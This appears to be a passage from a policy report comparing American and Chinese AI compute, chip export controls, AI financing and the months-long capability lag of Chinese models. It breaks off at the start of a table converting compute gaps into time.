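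In its forecast of 1%, Epoch AI already assumes that CXMT expands HBM production rapidly, from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. The December reports therefore support the forecast more than they overturn it, though they cast some doubt on its figure for 2026. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an AI chip, so wafers that CXMT started in November can't be in chips this year. Unless CXMT made a lot of HBM earlier in the year, Huawei will not have finished 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM by the end of December.

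How many AI chips China can make in 2030 depends on how many factories it builds. Epoch AI cites analysts who expect CXMT to triple its DRAM capacity by then, and thinks the company's HBM capacity could grow tenfold from the end of 2026. 林 reports lower figures from Nomura, with about 350,000 wafers a month at the end of this year and a target of 600,000 in 2030. If 30% of those wafers went to HBM, CXMT's HBM capacity would grow sixfold. Epoch AI also considers an optimistic case in which Chinese manufacturers reach a combined 2 million DRAM wafers a month. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

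Huawei is developing its own HBM too. It will present a custom design at a major chip conference in February 2027, according to *华为、长鑫靠近先进存储核心地带，向三星、SK海力士发起挑战* (李, 2026). The conference accepts only designs that engineers have built and measured in silicon, so Huawei must have a working sample, but that is little evidence that it can make the memory cheaply or in volume.

### Larger systems and stacked chips

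Huawei tries to make up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due this quarter and links up to 8,192 chips in one high-speed network, while Nvidia's standard system links 72. In Nvidia's system, though, every chip can exchange data with every other chip at full speed at the same time. Huawei cannot do that for thousands of chips, so it connects them in layers, and congestion can delay data travelling between distant chips.

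The arrangement particularly suits models made up of many "experts", only a few of which process any given piece of text. Many large models are built this way. Spreading the experts over more chips gives the model more memory, and most messages between chips are tiny, so the slower links matter less. Huawei has not published measurements of how well the SuperPoD handles heavier traffic.

Software is another handicap. Developers have worked with Nvidia's CUDA for much longer than with Huawei's equivalent, CANN. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. This could change as export controls push Chinese developers towards Ascend and Huawei fixes the problems they run into.

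Huawei's long-term plan is to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Stacking two layers can nearly double the number of transistors in a given area without better lithography. Huawei is starting with phone chips, and reports that its first folded one, in 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre and uses 41% less power. AI chips are larger and hotter than phone chips, drawing hundreds of watts, and yield falls quickly when a manufacturer joins two large dies without testing them first. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, about half of two-die stacks would work for phone chips, but fewer than 2% would for 800-square-millimetre dies.

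Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until 2030. Nvidia's Feynman generation, due in 2028, will reportedly also stack logic, on a process that is already far denser. Epoch AI calculates that Feynman will have more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with about 137 million for that year's Ascend chip.

### American controls since 2022

In October 2022, the United States began restricting sales to China of advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of chipmaking equipment. Nvidia responded with slower versions for Chinese customers, and the government restricted those too in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay under the new limits. In December 2024, the government added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a step that had become an obvious way to hold back China's own chips.

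US export policy then tightened and loosened several times. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips across most of the world. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It had stopped sales of the H20 to China in April, but approved limited exports a few months later. By autumn, Chinese regulators had told companies not to buy the H20. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, but the Chinese government has not approved imports on a large scale.

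Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent restricted chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers rent the equivalent of about a million H100s abroad, so the rule should cover nearly all of the large clusters.

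Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing access to future chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although American companies building there are exempt if the supplier reports the shipment. Another part of the rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. In 2024, Huawei got about $500 million of wafers from TSMC by ordering through another company, Sophgo.

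Early effects are visible in Southeast Asia. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four countries there, that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and that banks have put loans on hold. They value the affected trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. They also point out that Chinese companies may still legally build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad, which leaves a gap in the controls.

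The rule sets up a licensing system and does not forbid all rentals. If the American government grants many licences, Chinese developers could keep much of their rented compute, and the government would know more about who was using it.

### The B30A calculation

In October 2025, the Trump administration was considering whether to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a planned chip with half the speed of the flagship B300 at about half the price. A buyer could match the computing power of a B300 cluster by ordering twice as many B30As, and IFP estimated that the B30A cluster would cost only about 20% more.

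IFP calculated how various policies would affect the amount of new compute each country acquired in 2026. It assumed that US companies would make the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s, that Chinese companies would make 167,000, and that American customers would get 75% of the US-made chips that did not go to China. Under a complete ban with no smuggling, the United States would add 5.17 million and China 167,000, a ratio of 31 to 1.

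China's own production was so small in this calculation that modest imports changed the result greatly. If smugglers obtained 4% of US-made chips, China would gain another 276,000 and the American advantage would fall to between 11 and 12 to 1. If the US government approved exports of the B30A and China bought 26% of Nvidia's planned output, matching its share of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, the ratio would be 4 to 1, or lower if those sales left fewer chips for everyone else. In IFP's most extreme case, all the American chip companies would sell comparable products to China, which would then acquire slightly more new compute than the United States.

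These forecasts cover only one year's additions. IFP put the existing American lead in AI supercomputers at about five to one. IFP also left out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and probably underestimated Chinese production. It counted a 910C as a fifth of a B300. At that rate, Epoch AI's newer estimate of Huawei's 2026 output equals about 230,000 B300s, more than IFP assumed for all of China. With that figure and IFP's other assumptions, the American advantage under a complete ban would be about 22 to 1 instead of 31 to 1. However, much of Huawei's output this year depends on foreign memory, which a strict ban would also try to block.

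The government later agreed to license the H200, which has about half the processing power of the B30A, so each H200 shipped to China would change the ratio about half as much.

### Two policies and their results in 2030

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, looks further ahead. It divides the compute installed in the United States by all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent, and compares this ratio under two American policies. Under a transactional policy, the government would let Chinese developers rent American chips, but only through large American cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, the government would stop most of that renting, crack down on smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences.

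Under the transactional policy, the gap peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027 and then falls. Under strict enforcement, the ratio doubles from 6 to 12 in 2027, because China would lose foreign chips long before it could replace them. By 2030, the gap depends as much on Chinese chip production as on American policy.

| US policy | Gap in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
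|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

In percentage terms, the transactional policy leaves China with 20% of the United States' compute if Chinese production grows slowly and 33% if it grows quickly. Strict enforcement leaves it with 6% under slow growth and 20% under fast growth. So access to American chips and fast growth in Chinese production each add about 14 percentage points, assuming the American total is similar in all four cases.

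These numbers also allow a rough test of the claim that controls backfire by speeding up Chinese production. In the worst case for the controls, strict enforcement would cause Chinese production to grow quickly, while the transactional policy would keep it slow. The gap in 2030 would then be 5 to 1 under either policy. If the controls sped up Chinese production by any less, strict enforcement would leave the United States further ahead. Strict enforcement would also give the United States a much larger lead in 2027, before the new Chinese factories could make much difference.

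China's prospects after a tie in 2030 would depend on which policy the United States had followed. After strict enforcement, China would own factories that could keep expanding. Under the transactional policy, it would depend on American cloud companies for much of its compute, and the United States could threaten to cut it off.

Epoch AI's estimates suggest that the fast-growth case would be hard to achieve. Suppose Nvidia's output stayed at about 100 million H100-equivalents a year from 2028 to 2030, and 72% of it went to the United States, in line with the country's share of past deliveries. The United States would add 216 million over the three years, and China would need about 43 million to keep the gap at 5 to 1. Even in Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei's annual output rises from around 1 million in 2028 to no more than 18 million in 2030. Other Chinese companies would add to China's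 total, but Google and other American chip designers would also add to the American total. A gap of 5 to 1 under strict enforcement therefore looks close to the best China could achieve.

### Do controls preserve the lead or speed up Chinese production?

Supporters of strict controls, including Anthropic, argue that the United States has a limited period in which its compute advantage matters most. They expect AI to take over much of the work of building its successors, and think the country with more compute at that point could pull further ahead. They also argue that American developers can slow down for safety only if China does too. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and others who want looser controls see self-improving AI as part of ordinary progress. They argue that tighter rules push China to build its own chip industry, and that selling to China keeps it dependent on American technology.

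CXMT's memory is some evidence for Huang's view. Chinese chipmakers have been buying foreign HBM through unofficial channels at up to several times the normal price, Reuters reports, and CXMT is going ahead despite poor yields because its customers can't get enough HBM. If those customers could buy freely from SK Hynix, few would want a slower product that also costs more. The controls have given CXMT a market, but they may not be why it entered, because it began developing HBM3E as early as 2024 and the United States did not restrict HBM until December of that year.

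China's treatment of American chips casts doubt on the idea that selling them to China would keep it dependent. When the United States allowed exports of the H20, Chinese regulators told companies not to buy it, and they have held back most H200 imports. Beijing seems willing to go without some foreign chips to protect demand for Chinese ones. Opponents of the controls could reply that Beijing would not have become so determined to do this if the United States had never cut off supplies.

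IFP's more basic objection is that demand is not what limits Chinese output. Huawei and other designers would gain little from extra customers if they could not make more chips. Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese companies have recently raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50%, partly because of the cost of memory, and they would have found that hard if they were short of customers. In the short run, sales of American chips to China would probably add to its total compute without much reducing what it makes for itself. Over several years they could reduce Chinese output more, by cutting into the profits that would help Chinese companies pay for new factories.

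Controls on equipment affect Chinese production more directly, and the government could tighten them whatever it decided about chip sales. IFP recommends banning exports to China of the DUV machines that SMIC needs for advanced chips and enforcing the controls on HBM more strictly. Such controls can also redirect Chinese investment. Most tools for bonding one die to another remain unrestricted, which Epoch AI thinks helped persuade Huawei that LogicFolding was feasible. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these tools, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter.

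Rhodium Group thinks the United States will probably not commit fully to either policy. Fear of Chinese retaliation discourages strict enforcement, and the influence of technology executives in the White House rises and falls. China is likely to keep building its own chip industry under either policy.

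## How much does American capital matter?

American companies are on course to spend about six times as much on AI infrastructure as Chinese companies in 2026. Most of this money goes on chips and the data centres that hold them, so much of the advantage is the compute gap counted again. Capital is a separate advantage only when there are chips to buy. As China's supply of chips has improved this year, its developers have begun to run short of cash.

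### Four ways to count the money

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts private investment in AI companies in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, or 23 to 1. These figures cover deals such as venture capital and private equity for AI companies that have received more than $1.5 million since 2013. They exclude stock market listings, takeovers, government funding and company spending from profits. A few deals account for much of the American total, and OpenAI's $40 billion funding round alone was more than three times the Chinese total.

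The Chinese figure is already out of date. *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (鞭牛士Bianews, 2026), a Chinese summary of Rhodium Group research, reports that Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI together raised about 9 billion yuan in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026, they raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) from private investors and stock market listings. The 2026 total is more than twice what Stanford HAI counts for all Chinese AI companies in 2025.

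Capital spending, the money companies put into long-lived assets such as chips and data centres, is a better guide to how much compute each country is adding. It also counts money from every source, including profits, loans and the state. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720 to $740 billion this year, up from the $650 billion they planned in April. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* forecasts that China will spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure, about double the 2025 figure, and estimates American data centre investment at around $800 billion.

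The gap will probably widen next year. Rhodium Group expects Chinese spending to grow by 39% in 2027, to $193 billion. The credit rating agency S&P expects Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX to spend more than $1.3 trillion between them, according to 界面新闻's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026). That would be nearly seven times the Chinese figure, although S&P counts all the six companies' capital spending and Rhodium Group counts only AI infrastructure. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the research firm TrendForce expects the combined capital spending of nine American and Chinese cloud companies to grow by 60%. Most of that spending is American, so this too suggests faster growth in the United States.

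| What the estimate counts | Period | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI companies | 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 to 1 |
| Spending on AI infrastructure | 2026 (forecast) | About $800 billion | $139 billion | About 6 to 1 |
| Annualised AI revenue of leading developers | August to September 2026 | $105 billion (two companies) | About $11 billion (six companies) | About 10 to 1 |
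| Public funding for AI | 2013 to 2024 (US), 2000 to 2023 (China) | $20.4 billion in federal contracts and grants | $184 billion from guidance funds | About 1 to 9 |

### How the Chinese state pays for AI

Government guidance funds are investment funds that Chinese authorities set up to earn a return while advancing the state's priorities. The $184 billion in the table is Stanford HAI's estimate of what these funds put into AI companies. Adding it to the $131.8 billion of private investment in China since 2013 would reduce the American advantage from nearly 6:1 to about 2.4:1. The sum is rough because the periods differ and some money may appear in both figures, since many private-looking funds raise their capital from the state. Rhodium Group's *The Mountain is High, the Lead Investor is Far Away* found that government funds and state-owned companies supplied 78% of the capital in Chinese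 private equity and venture funds in 2023.

The Chinese government has since created larger funds. Leia Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes a 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) national AI fund that began in January 2025 and a 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) venture fund that followed within a year. If both had spent all their money in 2025, they would have reduced that year's ratio from 23:1 to about 8:1. But they will spend it over many years, and the venture fund also invests in other fields, such as quantum computing and biotechnology.

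Loans and subsidies are harder to count. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* reports that small and medium-sized technology companies owed banks 3.27 trillion yuan at the end of 2024, 21% more than a year earlier, but that figure isn't limited to AI. Local governments provide many of the grants and tax breaks, and Rhodium Group's *Far From Normal* (2025) notes that China is unwilling to share the details. The report cites research that found more than 98% of companies listed on mainland exchanges received subsidies in 2020. State-owned banks and investors also provide loans and equity on better terms than the market would.

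Chinese state money goes mainly to hardware. 鞭牛士Bianews reports that state funds and related institutions provide about 25% of direct investment in Chinese AI this year. In chips and servers, state-backed investors provide 47% and banks, most of them state-owned, another 14%. Rhodium Group expects any further increase in state investment to favour chips over frontier AI laboratories. Such spending could ease China's chip shortage, its worst, over several years, but it does not help laboratories pay for computing time now.

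Some of the money is also wasted. National guidance funds are supposed to invest for 15 to 20 years, but Leia Wang explains that they pass their capital down through regional funds and private managers who want results much sooner. Local officials change posts every three to five years and prefer projects that will show progress before they leave. Deal terms discourage slow and risky research. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private equity deals let investors demand their money back, with interest, if the company misses a target such as a date for its stock market listing, and in about two-thirds of these cases the founder is personally liable.

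Investors also crowd into whatever Beijing names as a priority. China had at least 130 large language models by mid-2023, many of them nearly identical. Companies and local governments proposed more than 500 data centre projects in 2023 and 2024, and many sites have stood idle or run at 20 to 30% of capacity. At a quarter of capacity, each hour of useful computing costs up to four times as much as at full capacity.

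Leia Wang argues that this waste can still build an industry. About 500 Chinese electric vehicle companies started between 2015 and 2019, and roughly 400 later closed, but the survivors made cars so cheaply and efficiently that BYD overtook Tesla in 2025 as the largest seller of battery-electric cars. Competition among Chinese AI developers has also cut the price of using their models by more than 90%. The comparison works better for the spread of AI than for frontier models, because training one of the best models takes a lot of compute in one place, and dividing scarce chips among 130 developers makes that harder.

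### How revenue pays for better models

AI developers use revenue from their products to pay for more chips. They use these chips to train better models and serve more customers, which brings in more revenue. Investors speed up this loop by paying for chips before the revenue arrives. Epoch AI reports that rapid growth in revenue and funding has let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their compute faster than the world's total compute has grown.

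Epoch AI estimated in October that six Chinese companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* gives the breakdown. Anthropic earned about $65 billion at an annual rate and OpenAI about $40 billion. Among the Chinese companies, ByteDance earned about $4 billion, Alibaba $2.4 billion, Z.ai $1.8 billion, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek about $1 billion each, and MiniMax $0.8 billion.

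Anthropic's revenue is 36 times Z.ai's, but after subtracting the cost of serving customers, Anthropic has about 90 times as much left to reinvest. According to Rhodium Group estimates reported by 鞭牛士Bianews, Anthropic keeps about 65% of its revenue after those costs, while Z.ai kept about 26% in the first half of the year. At those margins, Anthropic would have about $42 billion a year left for research, staff and growth, and Z.ai would have less than $0.5 billion.

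Chinese developers earn less partly because they charge less. About 6% of the people who used MiniMax's apps in 2025 paid for them, similar to the roughly 5% of ChatGPT users who paid. But a standard subscription to MiniMax's video generator costs as little as 55 yuan (about $8), while ChatGPT Plus starts at $20.

Publishing a model's weights also lets other companies take its maker's customers. On 26 August, Z.ai released GLM 5.3 Flash as an open-weight model and offered it at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models. Within a day, 张 reports, 12 other companies were selling access to it, and by mid-September there were 26. Z.ai's share of the model's use on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days, while total use grew by 17%. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

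The 10% figure leaves out some of what Chinese companies gain from AI. The totals for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of access to their models. Alibaba reported $1.8 billion from AI-related products in one quarter, which is about $7.3 billion a year, or three times the figure in Epoch AI's comparison. ByteDance also earns money when the makers of AI-generated dramas buy advertising on its video app. However, the American total leaves out everything Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta earn from AI, so a fuller count would not necessarily favour China.

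Some Chinese companies are growing very fast. Z.ai's annualised revenue rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August. OpenAI and Anthropic grew more slowly in percentage terms, but over the same months they together added about $75 billion, roughly seven times the current revenue of all six Chinese companies combined.

### Does money or chip supply hold China back?

If chip supply is the limit, more money cannot buy a Chinese company much more compute. Tencent's capital spending, for example, fell in 2025 because it had trouble obtaining AI chips, according to Rhodium Group, while Alibaba could make its own and had better access to data centres abroad. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu were not short of money that year, with a combined free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and capital spending) of 170 billion yuan.

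This year Chinese factories have supplied more chips, and the three companies spent 208 billion yuan on capital projects in the first half. Their free cash flow fell to minus 16 billion yuan. Tencent's capital spending understates what it paid for AI, because it also made about 51 billion yuan of AI-related advance payments in the second quarter. Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* reports that Alibaba's capital spending rose 75% in the same quarter while its net profit fell 75%.

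Money has started to matter more as chips have become easier to get. Stan (2026), in *China’s AI financing gap*, quotes DeepSeek's founder: "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium Group study, thinks finance will probably be more decisive than chip controls in the long run, but Leia Wang argues that the supply of funding is not China's binding constraint. They disagree partly because they study different companies. Wang mostly studies young companies, which state funds finance generously, while Wright studies the companies that pay for data centres and frontier models.

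The new American limits on renting chips abroad could make hardware the tighter constraint again. Tencent and Alibaba warned in November that these limits would slow their growth in AI. American developers can also have more money than they can use if they lack electricity or memory.

### What another $10 billion would buy

Alibaba recently sold about $10.2 billion of new shares to fund AI development. That much money would buy very different things in the United States and China. The table uses Epoch AI's assumed prices of $40,000 for an Nvidia B300 and $20,000 for a Huawei Ascend 950DT, along with ChinaTalk's construction costs.

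| What $10 billion buys | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leading chips | 250,000 Nvidia B300s | 500,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs |
| Total computing speed of those chips, with China's set at 1 | 3.4 | 1 |
| Total memory speed of those chips, with China's set at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Order as a share of all AI chips the maker will ship in 2026 | About 4% | About 33% |
| Data centre construction alone, without chips | 1 gigawatt | 1.7 gigawatts |

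The Chinese buyer could not get the chips this year. Huawei expects to make only about 320,000 of the 950DT in 2026, so it could not fill an order for 500,000 even if it turned away every other customer. The extra money would mostly raise prices or move chips from one Chinese company to another, without adding to the country's total. Nvidia cannot expand its output quickly either, but it sells to customers around the world, so an American buyer who outbids a foreign one increases American compute.

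The American buyer would still need somewhere to put the chips. At Epoch AI's rate of $44 billion per gigawatt, $10 billion pays for a complete site with about 230 megawatts of server power. The buyer could also rent. OpenAI has agreed to pay Oracle $300 billion over five years for 4.5 gigawatts, and at that price $10 billion would rent 750 megawatts for one year.

A Chinese investor could put the money into chip factories instead. The latest phase of China's national chip fund has 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), so another $10 billion would enlarge it by about a fifth. The extra chips would arrive years later, and only if the factories could get the equipment they need.

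### Could American spending collapse?

American technology companies used to pay for their data centres largely out of profits, but they now borrow much more. Rhodium Group calculates that the combined free cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026. Their net borrowing rose from $90 billion to $163 billion. According to 界面新闻, S&P expects the six companies it follows to spend more cash than they generate in both 2026 and 2027, and does not expect a recovery until 2029.

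The spending also depends on a small number of companies. OpenAI has agreed to pay Oracle $60 billion a year from 2027, about one and a half times its current annualised revenue. If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would have to find other customers for several gigawatts of computing capacity, perhaps when other buyers were cutting back too.

The returns on data centre investment are uncertain in both countries. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue equals about 13% of this year's American data centre investment. Rhodium Group puts the equivalent figure for China at less than 8%. But companies do not have to recover the cost of a data centre in a single year, so these percentages overstate the problem.

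A fairer test compares revenue with the annual cost of data centres, which Epoch AI puts at $8.5 billion per gigawatt. If companies spent $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027 entirely on data centres at $44 billion per gigawatt, and found enough power for them, they would add about 48 gigawatts. That capacity would cost roughly $400 billion a year, and OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue would have to almost quadruple just to cover it.

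Recent growth makes this plausible. According to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), the two companies' combined annualised revenue more than quadrupled in 2025, then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. Even if growth slowed to a doubling each year, revenue would reach $420 billion by August 2028. The developers have other costs, including salaries, but Google, Meta and Microsoft also earn money from AI that would help pay for the data centres. If growth slowed much below doubling, many of these investments would lose money.

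The rating agency Moody's notes that American cloud companies hold hundreds of billions of dollars in cash and securities, and thinks they could absorb high spending for 12 to 24 months without much damage to their credit, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese cloud firms AI spending to trail US peers* (2026). Smaller companies that have borrowed to build data centres would be less able to do so.

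*The AI Financial Fault Line* (Cytera, 2026) argues that China's way of financing AI may withstand a downturn better than America's. Chinese cloud companies have borrowed little, and state investors can keep spending when private ones leave. Chinese start-ups, though, depend heavily on share prices. Investors value DeepSeek at 163 times its annualised revenue, compared with 34 times for OpenAI and 21 times for Anthropic. The STAR 50, an index of Chinese technology shares, has fallen 43% since late July. State funding can shrink too. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* explains that government venture funds rely partly on tax revenue and land sales. Local governments have created about 115 of these funds a year since 2019, down from 238 a year between 2013 and 2018.

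Even a severe American slump would not put China ahead on spending right away. If the six American companies spent half of what S&P expects in 2027, they would still spend more than three times what Rhodium Group forecasts for China. Their already installed chips would keep working, and export controls would stop Chinese developers from buying unwanted Nvidia chips at a discount. A slump lasting several years would do more damage, because chips become outdated quickly and developers would have less money to replace them.

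## Why are Chinese models only months behind?

The best Chinese models are about six to nine months behind the best American ones, although a sevenfold gap in compute would suggest a lag of more than a year. Chinese developers have adopted new methods quickly, designed models that need less computation and, to an unknown extent, trained on the outputs of American models. Chinese models came closest in the summer of 2026, and the gap in test scores has widened since.

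### Measuring the lag

A lag of 6 months means that the best Chinese model performs about as well as the best American model did 6 months earlier. Epoch AI measures performance with an index that combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. On this index, the lag of Chinese models averaged 7 months from 2023 to the end of 2025 and ranged from 4 to 14 months.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, estimates every model's ability and every task's difficulty together, using a method from exam design that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model with ability *a* solves a task of difficulty *d* with probability 1 / (1 + e^(d − a)), which is 50% when *a* equals *d*.

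With this method, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked only two months behind. DeepSeek had a product to promote, and CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to lead. But CAISI's result is harder to dismiss because it committed to its tests in advance.

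The two results differ mainly because CAISI used some unpublished tests. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, by training on its questions or similar ones. V4 Pro scored 97% on one set of competition mathematics problems, against 100% for GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

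In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag of six months for the model, which Z.ai had released in June. The pattern across tests was the same, with GLM-5.2 almost matching the American models in mathematics but scoring only 42% on PortBench.

Long tasks also tend to show a larger gap. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models finished it in six and seven. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), puts GLM-5.2 four months behind on short cyber tasks and seven months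 behind on long ones.

Chinese models' results vary more on office work. Surge AI, a company that sells training data, publishes a set of benchmarks called *DAYJOB*. In its tax test, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol completed 22% of the work, barely more than GLM-5.3 at 21.4% and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max at 20.3%. Kimi K3 completed only 13.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 6.9%.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the American research group METR, estimates how long a software task can be, in human working time, before an AI agent fails half the time. It is of limited use for tracking the gap between Chinese and American models over a longer period, because the newest Chinese model it covers is Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. An earlier METR study found that DeepSeek's models from mid-2025 were about as good at such tasks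 as the leading models of late 2024.

### Why some rankings show almost no gap

Other comparisons put the two countries nearly level. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford HAI found a gap of 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reported a gap of around 3% in October and called it the lowest on record.

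Stanford HAI has based such comparisons on Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers to the same request and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players, and the best models score around 1,500. At that level, a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, so voters prefer the higher-rated model about 56% of the time.

Such votes hide differences in ability. Most requests are easy enough for either model to answer well, so voters choose by style and layout. When a request is hard, many voters can't tell which answer is correct. Voters also rarely wait while a model works for hours on a large program.

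Percentage differences between ratings are also misleading because the zero point is arbitrary. CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, so the Chinese model was 37% lower. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce that difference to 20%, but GPT-5.5 would still have about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

### Did the lag grow in 2026?

Chinese developers gained ground until the summer. CAISI's estimate of their lag fell from eight months in April to six in June. UK AISI found that open-weight models lagged by 4 to 7 months in cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for earlier models. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the performance gap averaged 10 to 15% over the previous year before falling to 6% in June. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the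 US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 entered the ranking of Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, in third place in July. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot AI itself published, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that by December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top ten places in that ranking. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47 points, 18 fewer than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The gap had been 12 points little more than a month earlier. Since then, the best American score had risen by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1.

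Huxiu also compares the 18-point gap with one of only 4 points in January, but Artificial Analysis has since changed its index. Unpublished questions now carry 60% of the weight and complex agent tasks 55% (a question can be both). Chinese models do worse on both kinds, so part of the growth since January comes from a harder test. The rise from 12 points to 18 is better evidence of a real change.

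When American models improve faster, Chinese models can fall further behind in ability while staying the same number of months behind. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trailed closed models by an average of 8 points on its index in early 2026. Epoch AI reports that the best score on that index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points would take about seven months, but the measured lag was only four months because American models were improving faster than the trend. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and a year later Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

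The lag in months has probably grown too, but by less than the points suggest. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about three months in October 2025, four months in May 2026 and, for cyber tasks alone, six to seven months this October. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the lag at up to nine months.

| Source | What it compares | Period | Lag |
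|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, overall ability | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, overall ability | Early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall ability | April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall ability | June 2026 | 6 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, cyber tasks | June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyber tasks | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
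| Dan Wang, Hoover Institution | Leading laboratories, his own judgement | November 2026 | 6 to 9 months |

### Converting the compute gap into time

Suppose American developers have *R* times as much compute as Chinese developers, and their compute grows by a factor of *g* each year. Chinese developers are then ln *R* / ln *g* years behind in compute. If *R* is 7 and *g* is between 4 and 5, they are 14.5 to 17 months behind.

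| American advantage in compute | Months if compute grows 5 times a year | 4 times a year | 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
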